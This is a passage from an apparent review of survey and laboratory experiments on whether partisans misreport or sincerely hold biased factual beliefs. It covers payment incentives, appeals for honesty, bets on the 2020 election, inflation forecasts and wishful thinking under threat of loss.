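The terms these respondents accepted suggest how little they knew. Someone who placed the slider at random would be right about 17% of the time, so a respondent with no idea would do better to choose "don't know" and take a certain 20% of the payment for a correct answer. But if she could rule out just a fifth of the line, a random guess along the rest would succeed 21% of the time, slightly better than the certain 20%. Respondents offered that 20% still chose "don't know" 46% of the time. Bullock and colleagues conclude that those who did so regarded almost every answer as equally likely.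 The conclusion is a bit strong, because someone who dislikes gambling, or who likes being frank about her ignorance, would take the certain money even if she had a hunch.

Much of the fall in the gap from 0.058 to 0.028 probably came from how "don't know" answers were scored. A "don't know" has no place on a scale from Republican to Democratic answers, so Bullock and colleagues gave every "don't know" on a question the same middling score, whichever party the respondent supported. This is reasonable, since people who choose it give up the chance to cheer for their party, but it means that each "don't know" shrinks the gap automatically. If 48% of answers move to a common score and the other 52% stay as divided as before, a gap of 0.058 falls to 0.030, almost exactly the gap observed. So the people who still gave a figure were probably about as divided as those in the group paid only for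 correct answers.

The first-round answers fit this reading. People who later chose "don't know" were 13% further from the truth in that round than the others, but equally partisan. Paying for correct answers left part of the gap in place, and Bullock and colleagues attribute at least half of that remainder to people who knew they didn't know the answer. Some of those people may have been cheering, as in the model. Others may have leaned slightly and sincerely towards their party's answer, but not confidently enough to turn down the guaranteed payment for "don't know".

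People may make such admissions without being paid. In *A Measurement Gap?*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) asked people about politicised facts such as Obama's birthplace. In a version modelled on commercial polls, respondents were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the truth suited their party. The gap was 21 points when the survey offered "don't know", assured people that it was fine not to know and asked them not to look anything up. Shen, Sood and Weitzel take this as evidence that partisan gaps come mainly from people guessing when they don't know the answer, rather than misreporting what they know.

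A further result from 2012 points the same way. If respondents had been hiding correct figures, money should have brought their answers closer to the truth. In an appendix, Bullock and colleagues report that it didn't: the average distance from the truth was 0.28 of the scale with the flat fee and 0.28 with payment for correct answers. Democrats and Republicans moved towards each other without becoming more accurate. (With payment for "don't know", the distance fell to 0.13, but the calculation counted every "don't know" as perfectly accurate.)

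### An appeal that cost nothing

Prior and colleagues measured bias as the excess of congenial over uncongenial errors. Their survey firm had recruited its panel by dialling random telephone numbers and supplied internet access where people needed it, so their samples were closer to the general public than a group of Mechanical Turk workers. Among the 618 people who completed the 2004 survey, bias was 12.9 percentage points without payment and 8.1 points at $1 per correct answer. In 2008, 1,511 people completed the survey. Among those whose questions did not mention President Bush, bias was 9.9 points without payment and 3.8 points at $2 per correct answer.

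A third group in 2008 earned nothing for correct answers and instead read a short appeal. In it, the researchers explained that they wanted to find out whether government statistics about the economy were reaching the public, and that the questions had right and wrong answers. They added in red letters that "it is really important that you answer these questions as accurately as you can". Bias in this group was 3.4 points, so the appeal reduced it about as much as payment did.

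If an appeal of a few sentences can have the same effect as paying $2 an answer, respondents were probably not weighing the pleasure of cheering against a sum of money, and it makes little sense to put a price such as 17 cents on that pleasure. In Bullock and colleagues' model, an appeal could work by making honesty worth more than 1, which has the same effect as raising I. Prior and colleagues suggest that the appeal also changes how people understand the task. In their view, many partisans treat a factual question about the economy as a request for their opinion of the president unless told otherwise.

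An appeal is attractive to survey designers because it needs no budget and nobody has to decide how close an answer must be to earn a reward. But the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence for money. The estimated falls in 2008 were 6.6 points for the appeal and 6.1 for the money, with standard errors of 3.5 and 3.8, so one treatment could have been several points better than the other. Prior and colleagues used one-sided tests because they had predicted the direction of the effect. On a two-sided test, neither 2008 fall would be significant at the usual 5% level, although the fall for money across both years would.

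Results also varied by question. According to Prior and colleagues' appendix, money made answers about the price of petrol less partisan, but the appeal had no effect. Neither made answers less partisan on the share of Americans who leave enough money to owe estate tax. Bullock and Lenz report that two other teams, one of them Bullock and colleagues, also tried brief appeals and found no clear effect.

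In 2008, respondents who received the appeal or the offer of money were also told they would see how many questions they had got right. The untreated group's instructions didn't say this, so some of the treated respondents may have tried harder just to avoid an embarrassing score. This can't explain the 2004 result, because both groups expected to see their scores that year.

In 2004, money raised the share of correct answers from 31.5% to 37.2%, as one would expect if some respondents had known the figure or could work it out. The appeal left that share almost unchanged, at 33.5% against 33.2%, but errors favouring the respondent's party fell by 3.4 points and errors in the other direction rose by 3.2. People who had been withholding the right answer would presumably have given it, so these respondents look more like people who had been guessing in their party's favour and then stopped.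 Each of these shifts is small compared with its margin of error, though.

### Who responds, and to which questions

Prior and colleagues also asked the 2008 respondents to identify office-holders such as the Speaker of the House and the president of Iran. Without an incentive, people who did well gave more partisan answers about the economy than people who did badly. That difference disappeared when respondents were offered money or given the appeal. Neither treatment had any effect on the least knowledgeable respondents.

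The model predicts this pattern. Knowledgeable people are more likely to hold a confident belief that conflicts with the party line, so they are more likely to gain by abandoning the party line. People who are only 50% sure have nothing to gain. But knowledgeable people also have more in their memories to search, so they would respond more strongly even if the incentive only made people think harder.

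Half of the 2008 respondents saw questions that mentioned President Bush, such as one about the price of petrol since he took office. Their answers were somewhat more partisan, and the incentives had only about half as much effect, but neither difference was large enough to be convincing.

Roush and Sood's *An Unclear Gap* (2026) provides stronger evidence that naming a politician matters. They told respondents that unemployment had declined from 5.0% to 4.8% in 2016 and asked whether it had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. Some versions mentioned President Obama and others the Republican Congress. In a 2020 survey of 1,425 partisans, 62% said "got better" when the question mentioned their own side and 46% when it mentioned the other. A smaller survey in 2023 found a difference of 6 points, which could be due to chance. Everyone saw the same figures, so such a gap need not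 reflect disagreement about the facts. People may differ over whether a fall of 0.2 points counts as an improvement, and it would be hard to pay for accuracy on that question because it has no correct answer.

If respondents in the payment experiments were saying what they thought a liberal professor wanted to hear, payment should have had its largest effect where the truth favoured Democrats. Bullock and Lenz checked this for the seven questions in Bullock and colleagues' experiments where the truth clearly favoured one party. Payment narrowed the partisan gap by 12 percentage points where the truth favoured Republicans and by 7 where it favoured Democrats.

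### Reading a gap that remains and a gap that closes

About 45% of the gap survived the prize draw in 2008, and about 40% survived payment for correct answers in 2012. It would be natural to treat this remainder as the true extent of partisan disagreement. The model shows why that would be a mistake. With I = 1, each of these three Democrats says "fell":

- One thinks there is a 70% chance that unemployment fell. She is being sincere.
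- Another gives it only a 10% chance, but her taste for cheering is 2, and the payment deters only people below 1.6.
- The third is at 50% and has a slight preference for her party.

A researcher can't tell them apart by paying for correct answers. A much larger payment would change the second woman's answer, and a payment for "don't know" would probably change the third's. The first would keep her answer either way, unless the money made her think again. To measure sincere disagreement, a researcher would need both payments, and the one for correct answers would have to be large enough that raising it further wouldn't change the answers. The estimates at $1 are too imprecise to show that $1 was large enough.

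The part of the gap that closes is just as hard to interpret, because payment encourages people to answer honestly as well as to think carefully. A Democrat who switches from "fell" to "rose" when paid may have believed "rose" all along, so a smaller gap does not show that anyone's belief changed.

Neither study can show whether people kept their new answers once the payments stopped. Bullock and colleagues asked their questions only before and during the payments, and Prior and colleagues asked theirs only once.

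## Later survey experiments and the pooled estimate

By 2026, the political scientist Matthew Graham had collected the original data from 44 American studies that tried to make answers to partisan questions more sincere. The studies come from 25 articles and preprints, including work by Bullock and colleagues and Prior and colleagues. The treatments reduced partisan differences by about a quarter on average across 242 questions, according to *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, PoliSciData's summary of Graham's article in the *American Political Science Review*. Bullock and colleagues had found larger reductions, of 55% and 60%, when they rewarded correct answers.

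The average Democrat and the average Republican in Graham's data were about 19% of the answer scale apart without treatment and about 14% apart with it. This reduction of 4.7 points has a standard error of 0.7, so there is little doubt that such treatments have some effect.

Some of the original studies compared the parties' average answers, and others counted congenial errors. Graham rescored the answers both ways, estimated the effect in each study separately and averaged the estimates. The average was almost the same with either scoring method.

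His averaging method allows the true effect to differ between studies, and it clearly does, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the true effects follow a bell curve, two-thirds of them lie between about 2 and 8 points, and around one in seventeen treatments has no effect or widens the gap. The pooled estimate of a one-quarter reduction in the gap is therefore a poor guide to the effect on any single question.

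Democrats and Republicans also agreed more than a list of gaps would suggest. Across questions, the correlation between the parties' average answers was 0.81 without treatment and 0.86 with it. Part of this correlation only reflects the mix of questions, since people of both parties give similar answers to easy ones.

### What worked, and on which questions

Researchers have tried several treatments, with different results:

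- Payment for correct answers (23 treatments) narrowed the gap by about 6 points, or a third.
- Requests or pledges to answer honestly narrowed it by about 2 points.
- Some researchers first asked the question that they thought respondents really wanted to answer. For example, partisans often label opinions they share as facts, and they do this less once they have had a chance to say that they agree. The average effect was again about 2 points, but only one of the five articles gave consistent evidence of any effect.
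- In a list experiment, respondents say how many statements on a list they agree with, without saying which. Some see a list that includes the partisan claim and others see the same list without it, so the difference in the average count shows how many people agree with the claim. None of these experiments found evidence of insincere answers.

Payment may work best because it is the strongest motive, or because it has side effects that a polite request lacks, such as leading respondents to look up the answer. If enough of them do, the gap closes even if nobody had been insincere.

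The evidence was strongest for questions about the economy, guns, immigration and the popularity of presidents, and weakest for questions about COVID-19, party stereotypes and dating preferences. But 29 of the 44 studies covered a single topic, and only eight used more than one technique. If nothing seemed to work on a topic, researchers may just have tried a weak technique.

### Misreporting or congenial inference

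Graham considers deliberate misreporting (cheerleading) and congenial inference as explanations for these effects. He counts both as expressive responding because the answer is more partisan than the information in the person's memory. PoliSciData attributes the whole quarter to "cheerleading" in the headline of its summary, which is a stronger claim than Graham makes.

Graham looked for signs of either process by comparing groups of respondents. Strong partisans should enjoy cheering more, and their loyalty should bias their memory more. Educated people should be more likely to know which answer suits their party, and they may be better at convincing themselves it is true. Under both accounts, the treatments should have larger effects on strong partisans and on the educated.

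The treatments reduced the partisan gap by similar proportions among people who only leaned towards a party, weak partisans and strong partisans, ranging from a fifth to just over a quarter. The estimated effect was slightly smaller among more educated people, contrary to the prediction, at about 4.4 points for those with graduate degrees and 5.8 for those who had not gone beyond high school. The clearest difference was by race, which neither account predicts. The treatments changed white respondents' answers by 5.7 points and Black respondents' by 1.9.

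This is weaker evidence against both explanations than it might seem. In Bullock and colleagues' model, someone with a strong taste for cheering keeps cheering when offered a dollar. A treatment could therefore have the same effect on strong and weak partisans even if many more of the strong ones were misreporting. Both explanations also make the same predictions here, so no result could have distinguished between them.

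Better evidence comes from cases where respondents are unlikely to have simply inferred the answer that suits their side. After Donald Trump claimed that his inauguration had drawn a larger crowd than Barack Obama's, Schaffner and Luks showed people photographs of both crowds and asked which was larger. About 15% of Republicans picked the photograph with visibly fewer people, compared with 4% of Democrats. Biased memory is an unlikely explanation, because the photographs were on the screen. At a time when Republican politicians were attacking postal voting, Shino, Smith and Uribe asked Florida voters how they usually voted and compared the answers with official records. Many Republicans who usually voted by mail claimed that they voted in person.

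So some partisans do misreport, but these cases can't show how common misreporting is on ordinary questions about the economy. Khanna and Sood tried a more general test, announcing the payment only after respondents had read the question. By then a respondent has probably made her inference, so the money mainly discourages her from misreporting it. This works only for the first question, because afterwards she expects to be paid.

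### What people choose to read

Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, studied how people look for information by letting respondents choose what to read before each question. They paid some respondents for correct answers. The topics included unemployment, climate change, voter fraud in 2016 and the claim that Obama had wiretapped Trump. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, report that the effect of payment in that experiment was one-third of the partisan divide.

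Payment had no effect on the partisan divide in what people chose to read. Respondents' web-browsing records showed a similar divide outside the survey, so people who picked a partisan source in the survey were not just pretending to prefer it. Graham sees the unchanged reading choices as evidence against one form of congenial inference, because people would probably seek out different sources if money made them more even-handed. That makes misreporting a likelier explanation for the third of the divide in answers that disappeared.

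Peterson and Iyengar focus more on the two-thirds that remained, and conclude that partisans seek out congenial news and sincerely adopt the false beliefs that come with it. The experiment is better evidence that the beliefs are sincere than that partisans choose news for comfort. A woman who thinks Fox News is the most reliable source will choose it to win a dollar, just as she does at home, even if she has no wish to be comforted.

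### Questions about a dangerous disease

A pandemic gives people a personal reason to get the facts right, and some evolutionary psychologists argue that people process information more carefully when their survival is at stake. Peterson and Iyengar (2022), in *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, tested whether partisan divides over COVID-19 were less sincere or smaller than divides over other issues. In July 2020 they recruited a sample through the pollster YouGov, matched to the American voting-age population, and analysed the 1,447 people who supported or leaned towards a party.

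Respondents answered five factual questions about the virus. Before each question, they learned its general subject and chose one of five real news reports, which came from the left-leaning Huffington Post, the right-leaning Fox News or Breitbart, CNN, the New York Times and a health expert. Random assignment determined whether they earned nothing extra, 25 cents or $1 for each correct answer.

In the unpaid group, Republicans were 34 percentage points more likely than Democrats to choose the right-leaning source and 9 points less likely to choose the expert. Democrats did better on questions about whether official figures exaggerated the number of deaths, whether a Chinese laboratory had made the virus, and whether scientists agreed that hydroxychloroquine was a treatment. The answer scored as correct on the laboratory question followed the scientific consensus of the time. Republicans did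 better on whether several Western European countries had more deaths per head than the United States. About 81% of each party's supporters knew that the disease disproportionately killed people aged 65 and over.

Paying 25 cents raised the share of correct answers by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1 to 3), and paying $1 raised it by 3 points (1 to 5). The payments hardly changed which news participants chose. Accuracy is an imperfect test of misreporting because the partisan gap can shrink while accuracy stays the same, as happened in Bullock and colleagues' 2012 experiment. However, Peterson and Iyengar report similar results for the partisan gap.

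Later in the survey, the same people answered political questions about unemployment, crime by immigrants, climate change, gun control and voter fraud. Without payment, the average partisan divide was 32 points on these questions and 29 on those about COVID-19. Payment raised accuracy on the political questions by 5 points at 25 cents and by 4 points at $1. The 25-cent payment raised accuracy less on the COVID-19 questions, which suggests that people were, if anything, more sincere about COVID-19. The comparison is imperfect because the questions differed and those about COVID-19 always came first.

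The payments may have had so little effect partly because respondents had just read different reports. The reports usually mentioned the relevant fact, but those from partisan outlets sometimes left it out. A respondent who had just read one of those might not know the answer, however hard she tried.

Everyone in this experiment faced the same pandemic, so the random assignment tests the effect of accuracy incentives, not of the danger itself. In a talk summary published by the Shorenstein Center (2021), Iyengar also reports that partisan divides were smaller among people who were worried about becoming infected, but larger among the elderly, who were at greater risk.

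Comparing people by age is more informative than comparing them by how much they worry about infection, because worry may be a result of people's beliefs about the virus and age is not. A Republican who worries has probably already rejected the idea that the virus is harmless. The larger partisan divides among the elderly suggest that being in danger did not by itself make people more realistic, although older people may also have stronger party loyalties or watch more partisan news.

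### Bets on a stolen election

Paying for correct answers is a poor way to measure belief that fraud decided the 2020 election, because people who believe it may give the answer they expect the researchers to reward. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, avoided this problem by letting people bet on events whose outcomes would soon be known. Trump's allies were predicting that evidence of fraud would keep him in office or return him to it, and on a known date everyone would see whether he was president.

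In late November 2020, researchers asked Republicans who would be president on January 21. They then offered respondents a ticket for a $100 draw that would count only if the candidate they picked was president on that day. The share picking Trump fell from 26.6% without money at stake to 20.9% with it. So about a fifth of those who had predicted that Trump would stay in office seem not to have thought it the more likely outcome. This estimate may be too high, because a Trump supporter who bets on Biden may be hedging against disappointment.

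In July 2021, a rumour was circulating that Trump would be reinstated by the end of August. This time Graham and Yair randomly assigned people to an ordinary question or to a choice of tickets for a $500 draw. Among Republicans, 14.9% predicted reinstatement without money and 14.5% with it. The stakes were low, since with one prize among 4,885 respondents a winning ticket was worth about 10 cents on average, but 10 cents had been enough to change answers in Bullock and colleagues' experiment. About 8% of Democrats also predicted reinstatement, with or without money, despite having no obvious partisan reason to, so careless clicking probably accounts for some of the Republicans' answers as well.

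A bet on the presidency isn't quite a bet on fraud. Someone can believe that Biden stole the election and still expect him to get away with it. Graham and Yair therefore also asked about fraud directly, using methods that involve no money:

- Two kinds of appeal for honesty made almost no difference to Republicans' answers.
- Nor did first letting them say that some fraud had occurred, or that electing Biden was the wrong decision.
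- In a list experiment, an estimated 52.7% of Republicans agreed that Biden had won only because of fraud, compared with 55.0% who said so when asked directly.

The difference in the list experiment has a standard error of 5 points, so the experiment could have missed misreporting by one Republican in ten. Together, though, the results make it unlikely that most of these people were pretending.

A sincere belief may still be uncertain, and Republicans who blamed fraud were about evenly split between "definitely" and "probably". When Graham and Yair asked again in a second survey, those who had chosen "definitely" still averaged 0.91 on a scale where 1 means "definitely due to fraud". Republicans who had been equally sure of Trump's earlier claim about illegal votes in 2016 averaged only 0.64 when asked again.

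### Forecasts of inflation

In a preliminary paper on inflation, Rholes and Wabitsch found a much larger effect than the pooled estimate. They surveyed about 1,000 Americans in September 2024, when Biden was president, and about 1,000 in March 2025, after Trump had returned. Roughly half of the second group had also taken part in the first. Respondents typed in the inflation rate they expected over the next year. Everyone received $2 at once and a second payment a year later, which was either a fixed $4 or an amount up to $10 that depended on the accuracy of their forecast.

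Without the accuracy payment, supporters of whichever party was out of power expected much higher inflation. In March 2025, the average forecast was 14.9% among Democrats and −1.6% among Republicans. With the payment, the averages were 6.3% and −0.6%.

The paper uses the Wasserstein distance to compare all the answers, not just the averages. This distance is the average number of percentage points that the Democrats' forecasts would have to move to have the same distribution as the Republicans'. Payment reduced it by 75% in September and 66% in March, which gives the paper's headline figure of about 70%.

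The gap between the parties looks rather different on simpler measures. The table gives it in percentage points of expected inflation. The first two rows combine all the unpaid groups and all the paid groups, while the last compares one unpaid group with one paid group.

| Measure of the gap | Sept 2024, unpaid | Sept 2024, paid | Fall | March 2025, unpaid | March 2025, paid | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
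| Between medians | 1.0 | 0.1 | 90% | 3.2 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Between averages | 5.1 | 2.2 | 57% | 16.5 | 6.9 | 58% |
| Wasserstein distance | 8.6 | 2.2 | 75% | 18.2 | 6.1 | 66% |

The large gaps, such as the 16-point one, overstate the difference between a typical Democrat and a typical Republican. They come from people who typed in very high or negative figures, which still strongly influenced the results after Rholes and Wabitsch trimmed the most extreme 5% at each end. Most questions in Graham's collection offered a fixed set of answers, which limits how far apart two people can be. In March, when the parties' medians were clearly apart, the gap between them fell by 38%, close to the one-third reduction that Graham found for payment.

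The Wasserstein distance also reflects sampling noise. Two random samples from the same population will differ, and they will differ more when the answers are more scattered. Payment made answers less scattered within each party. Among Democrats in March, the middle half of the forecasts spanned 12 points without payment and 3 points with it. Some of the 70% reduction therefore probably reflects less noise rather than less partisanship.

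Still, noise can't explain everything. In September, payment made Republicans' forecasts much less extreme and hardly changed Democrats' forecasts. In March the pattern was reversed. The task and the payments were the same both times, but the president had changed. People whose party was out of power gave the most extreme forecasts and so had the most room to moderate them, but those forecasts were presumably extreme for partisan reasons.

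Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the gap to cheap talk, meaning that people say things they don't believe because they face no penalty for it. Their evidence doesn't rule out that payment also made people think more carefully. When the researchers paid for the first forecast, people were 13 percentage points less likely to give a round number, which suggests they made more effort.

Rholes and Wabitsch also showed everyone the Federal Reserve's inflation forecast and asked for a second estimate. Unpaid Democrats moved about 0.95 points for every point between their first estimate and the Fed's, and unpaid Republicans moved about 0.88. Among participants paid for accuracy both times, the two parties responded almost equally, because paid Democrats moved less than unpaid ones. If the researchers had only run the unpaid version, they would have concluded that Republicans learn less from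 the Fed.

### Similar forecasts, smaller effects

*Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparable experiment that Graham ran a few weeks later, in April and May 2025, using the same recruitment platform, Prolific. More than 2,500 people predicted economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet released, and some of them could earn a $2 bonus for a correct prediction. Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than Democrats without the bonus and 0.38 more optimistic with it, a fall of 14% that could easily be chance. When Graham scored the answers only by whether people expected things to get better, stay the same or get worse, the gap didn't change at all.

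The two experiments differ in their questions, their rewards and how far ahead people had to look, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. But their respondents came from the same platform in the same spring, so a change in the national mood is an unlikely explanation. Graham's simplest measure showed no effect, which makes sense because sorting answers into "better", "same" and "worse" gives extreme figures no extra weight.

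His experiment also separates effort from candour better than most. People who could earn the bonus spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, but the thoughts they wrote down before predicting were no more balanced than those of unpaid people. The extra effort didn't bring the parties' predictions closer together, which suggests that many partisans sincerely disagreed about where the economy was heading.

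In a study outside the United States, *Motivated Forecasts*, Marino Fages (2024) found an effect closer to the pooled estimate. In the week before the first round of Argentina's 2023 presidential election, 1,162 students and alumni of a public university forecast how the economy would do if each of the three main candidates won. Everyone had a chance at one of thirty $100 prizes. Half could earn extra chances by forecasting the economy accurately. The other half could earn them by accurately forecasting unrelated things, such as football results, so they also had a reason to take the survey seriously, but not to be careful about the economy.

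The clearest result concerned the "blue dollar", the price of a US dollar on the black market. A typical respondent's highest and lowest forecasts were 618 pesos apart without an incentive for accuracy, and this gap was 170 pesos, or 28%, smaller with one. Because the gap would also shrink if people became more cautious, the difference between the forecasts for a person's least and most favourite candidates is a better measure of partisanship. This difference fell by 23%, from 471 pesos, although Marino Fages had not planned that comparison in advance. For inflation and unemployment, both measures fell by too little to rule out chance.

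Only one candidate can win, so only a third of these forecasts could be checked. Someone who was sure that the candidate she disliked would lose could predict disaster under him without risking her accuracy payment. The experiment may therefore understate what a stronger incentive would do. Where the gap narrowed, it was mainly because people became less gloomy about the candidates they opposed, rather than much gloomier about their own.

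### True news from the other side

Judgements of news headlines show the same asymmetry. Rathje and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, ran four experiments with 3,364 Americans. Participants rated the accuracy of 16 political headlines, some true and some false. In the paid groups, they could earn $1 for getting at least 15 right, or 50 cents for 13 or 14. Independent fact-checkers determined the correct answers. Payment reduced partisan bias (the extra belief people gave to headlines that suited their side) by about 30%.

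Across the experiments, people who were paid for accuracy rated 52% of true headlines from the other side as accurate, compared with 37% without payment. For true headlines from their own side, the share rose from 62% to 67%. Payment barely changed belief in false headlines that suited people's own party. They rated just under a third of these as accurate with or without it.

Paid participants may have been guessing what the fact-checkers thought. Rathje and colleagues asked them whether they had given answers they didn't believe in order to earn the bonus, and assured them there was no penalty for saying yes. Only 2.6% said yes. In one experiment, they also asked unpaid participants whether they had ever called a headline true or false just because they liked or disliked it, and 4.5% said yes. These figures are probably too low, since people who misreport on a survey may not admit it when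 asked. Paid participants spent longer on each headline, 16.3 seconds compared with 14.4, so some of the improvement may come from more careful reading.

One experiment compared paying people for accuracy with asking them to be accurate without payment. The estimated effect of asking on partisan bias was a little under half that of paying, and could have been due to chance.

### Good news for democracy?

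Prior and colleagues described their original findings as "bad news for survey research, but good news for democracy". If partisans know more than they admit to an interviewer, they can still use that knowledge when they vote. Malka and Adelman (2022) object in *Expressive Survey Responding* that the evidence for this is weak and would be little comfort even if it were strong.

They point out that the first payment experiments asked mostly about matters that few partisans argue over, such as the exact rise in average temperature since the mid-twentieth century. The partisan gaps on these questions were already small, at 9 to 15 points, and payment narrowed them further. They argue that payment often has a much smaller effect on the questions that divide the parties most bitterly.

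The results on COVID-19 and the 2020 election fit this argument well. Peterson and Iyengar's 2021 experiment fits it less well, because payment reduced the divide by about a third on a set of questions that included voter fraud and the alleged wiretap. It seems payment can reduce the divide on heated topics but doesn't do so reliably.

Their deeper objection is that loyalty to a party or leader drives political behaviour, and factual beliefs mainly serve to justify it. If one justification becomes hard to defend, a partisan finds another. A Democrat who has to admit that unemployment fell under a Republican president can say that wages stagnated, or that the previous president deserves the credit, and still vote exactly as before. Rathje and colleagues found a hint of something similar. In the two experiments that tested it, paying people to judge headlines accurately did not make them better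 at choosing which ones they would share. But they weren't paid for their sharing choices, and those choices were hypothetical.

Malka and Adelman also argue that when a survey makes partisan answers costly, the answers reveal less about the loyalties that guide behaviour. This is consistent with the 2008 prize draw, in which people's unpaid answers predicted their votes better than answers given for a prize.

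Graham replies that predicting behaviour is different from measuring belief. Someone who knows that the 2020 election was fair doesn't believe it was fraudulent, even if he acts just like people who do. Graham sees a more serious difficulty in the fact that nobody knows how much of the effect is misreporting and how much is congenial inference. If it is mostly misreporting, the paid answers are closer to what voters think. If it is mostly congenial inference, the unpaid answers may be the better guide to how voters judge a government, because nobody pays them to be accurate when they do that either.

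## Laboratory tests of wishful thinking under different payments

Partisans may misreport their beliefs in a survey to support their side, and this is hard to rule out. Laboratory experiments can use questions on which nobody has a side, such as whether a striped patch tilted left or right. Researchers can also show everyone the same evidence and randomly assign which answer each person has reason to hope for. A bias that appears under these conditions and persists when people are paid for accuracy is hard to dismiss as misreporting. Engelmann and colleagues ran five such experiments, with 1,714 people in all.

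### One trial with a shock

Sixty people took part in Experiment 1, one at a time, in a laboratory at the University of Amsterdam. Each wore a stimulator on one wrist and set its strength by giving themselves shocks until they had rated three in a row at 7 to 9 on a pain scale with a maximum of 10.

In an earlier version of the paper, Engelmann and colleagues list what a participant sees in each trial:

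1. For a second and a half, the screen reminds her which tilt is dangerous and how large the prize is.
2. A small cross appears for three-quarters of a second, and then the patch flashes up.
3. She presses the left or right arrow key and moves a cursor to show how sure she is. She can take as long as she likes.
4. She waits between two and eight seconds to find out about the shock.
5. The screen shows "No Shock", or it shows "Shock!" and she feels one.

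Her answer does not affect the shock. She completes 216 trials in blocks of 18, and the dangerous tilt and the size of the prize change from one block to another.

The researchers measure wishful thinking by subtracting a participant's accuracy on threatening patterns from her accuracy on harmless ones. Someone who gets 75% of the harmless patterns right and 65% of the threatening ones has a bias of 10 points. Scores range from 100, for someone who always picks the harmless answer, to −100, for someone who always picks the threatening one. A habit of pressing the left key doesn't affect the score, because left is the threatening side in half of the blocks.

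### The bias in four experiments

The later experiments took place online and replaced the shock with a loss of money. Participants received a sum at the start and had a one-in-three chance of losing a fifth of it whenever the threatening pattern appeared. An animation of an exploding money bag accompanied each loss. In Experiment 3, people saw eight patches in four seconds and had to say whether they came from a mostly left-leaning or a mostly right-leaning set. In Experiment 4, they judged whether most of the dots were red or blue.

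| Experiment | People | Task | Threat | Low and high bonus | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | One patch | Electric shock | €1, €20 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | One patch | Losing £0.10 or £5 | £0.10, £8 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Eight patches | Losing £1 | £0.05, £10 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | 100 dots | Losing £1 | £0.05, £10 | 8.5 |

Across all four, people identified 78.1% of harmless patterns correctly and 69.8% of threatening ones. Since guessing would give 50%, the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over guessing.

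It isn't clear why the bias was four times larger in Experiment 2 than in Experiment 1. One possibility is that the recruitment message for Experiment 1 mentioned shocks, so people who were especially afraid of them stayed away. The size of the bias varies too much to predict how biased people would be in other situations.

Fear could also have made people less accurate without making them hopeful. To check this, Engelmann and colleagues included a part without losses in Experiments 2 and 4. Accuracy there fell between that for harmless and threatening patterns, as one would expect if hope biased answers in one direction. If fear had only distracted people, they would have been about as accurate on harmless patterns as they were in the part without losses.

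### Bonuses up to 200 times larger

In Experiment 1, the bias was 1.4 points smaller with the €20 prize than with the €1 prize, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Experiment 2, it was 16.6 points when a correct answer could earn 10 pence and 17.0 points when it could earn £8. In Experiments 3 and 4, where the high bonus was 200 times the low one, the bias did not fall significantly either.

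Participants noticed the money. With the high bonus, they took about 4% longer to answer in Experiment 2 and about 17% longer in Experiment 4, and they said they concentrated harder. They rated their concentration higher with the high bonus even in the first block, before they had experienced a different bonus, which makes it less likely that they were just trying to please the researchers. In Experiments 1 to 3, the extra effort didn't make them significantly more accurate.

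Some of the four experiments are more informative about payment than others. Based on the standard errors that Engelmann and colleagues report, the 95% confidence interval for Experiment 1 includes the possibility that the high bonus eliminated the bias completely. In Experiment 2, the largest reduction within the interval is 4.5 points, or about a quarter of the bias. In Experiment 3, it is 1.6 points, or just under two-fifths. The data are therefore consistent with a modest effect of payment, but not with a bias that shrinks in proportion as the bonus grows.

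The £8 bonus was also worth less than it sounds, because the researchers paid it for only one high-bonus trial, drawn at random. With up to 48 such trials, each answer was worth about 17 pence on average. But Bullock and colleagues narrowed the partisan gap by more than half with payments of ten cents, so people respond to sums of this size in some settings. The contrast makes sense if small payments in surveys mostly discourage cheering and lazy guessing, because a participant who has convinced herself that she sees a left tilt has no more accurate answer to give.

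A more serious problem is that some participants may have had no idea what they saw and picked the answer they preferred. They would have lost nothing by doing so, however large the bonus, like the unsure Democrat in Bullock and colleagues' model. In Experiments 2 to 4, the researchers recorded only the choice, so they couldn't tell such guesses from mistaken beliefs.

In Experiment 1, participants also stated their confidence. Someone with no idea should say 50%, and the researchers then count her belief in the correct answer as 50% whichever key she pressed. If the bias came only from guesses like these, it would disappear from the confidence measure. But Engelmann and colleagues report in the earlier version that participants' belief in the correct answer was still 3.1 points higher on harmless patterns than on threatening ones. So at least some participants were too sure of good news,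 although they stood to lose very little by exaggerating slightly.

### What the bias cost

Engelmann and colleagues estimate how much money wishful thinking cost participants in Experiment 2, where the bias was largest. Participants got 60.3% of threatening patterns right with £8 at stake, compared with 71.2% in the part without losses. A drop of 10.9 percentage points in the chance of keeping £8 is worth £0.87, about what a participant earned in ten minutes on Prolific.

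This is the expected loss for the whole session, and it applies only if the trial drawn for payment had a threatening pattern. When the pattern was harmless, wishful thinking pushed people towards the correct answer and so earned them money. Across both kinds of pattern, accuracy was only 2.7 points lower than in the part without losses, or about 20 pence of an £8 bonus. Engelmann and colleagues use the larger figure because in many real situations the truth is the frightening possibility, as it is for a patient who does have cancer. They also point out that a participant can't know beforehand whether her hope will be right, so unless she is completely unsure, moving away from what she thinks she saw lowers her expected payment.

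The experiment therefore shows that people will give up some money for a hopeful answer. It is weaker evidence that they would give up a lot, because nobody could lose more than a few pounds by being wrong.

### People who counted the dots

Experiment 4 gave participants a way to earn the bonus by working for it. They had time to count the dots, and a quick look often wasn't enough, because the majority colour had only 51 to 54 of the 100. The higher bonus raised accuracy by about 1.6 points. The bias in the whole sample still didn't fall significantly, but at the end Engelmann and colleagues asked people whether they had counted:

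- 214 said they never counted. They spent 3.1 seconds on each trial on average and got 73% right. The higher bonus did not reduce their bias.
- 154 said they sometimes counted, and spent 6.0 seconds. Their bias was smaller with the higher bonus, and the difference was significant at the 5% level.
- 36 said they always counted. They spent 14.4 seconds, got 88% right and showed little bias with either bonus.

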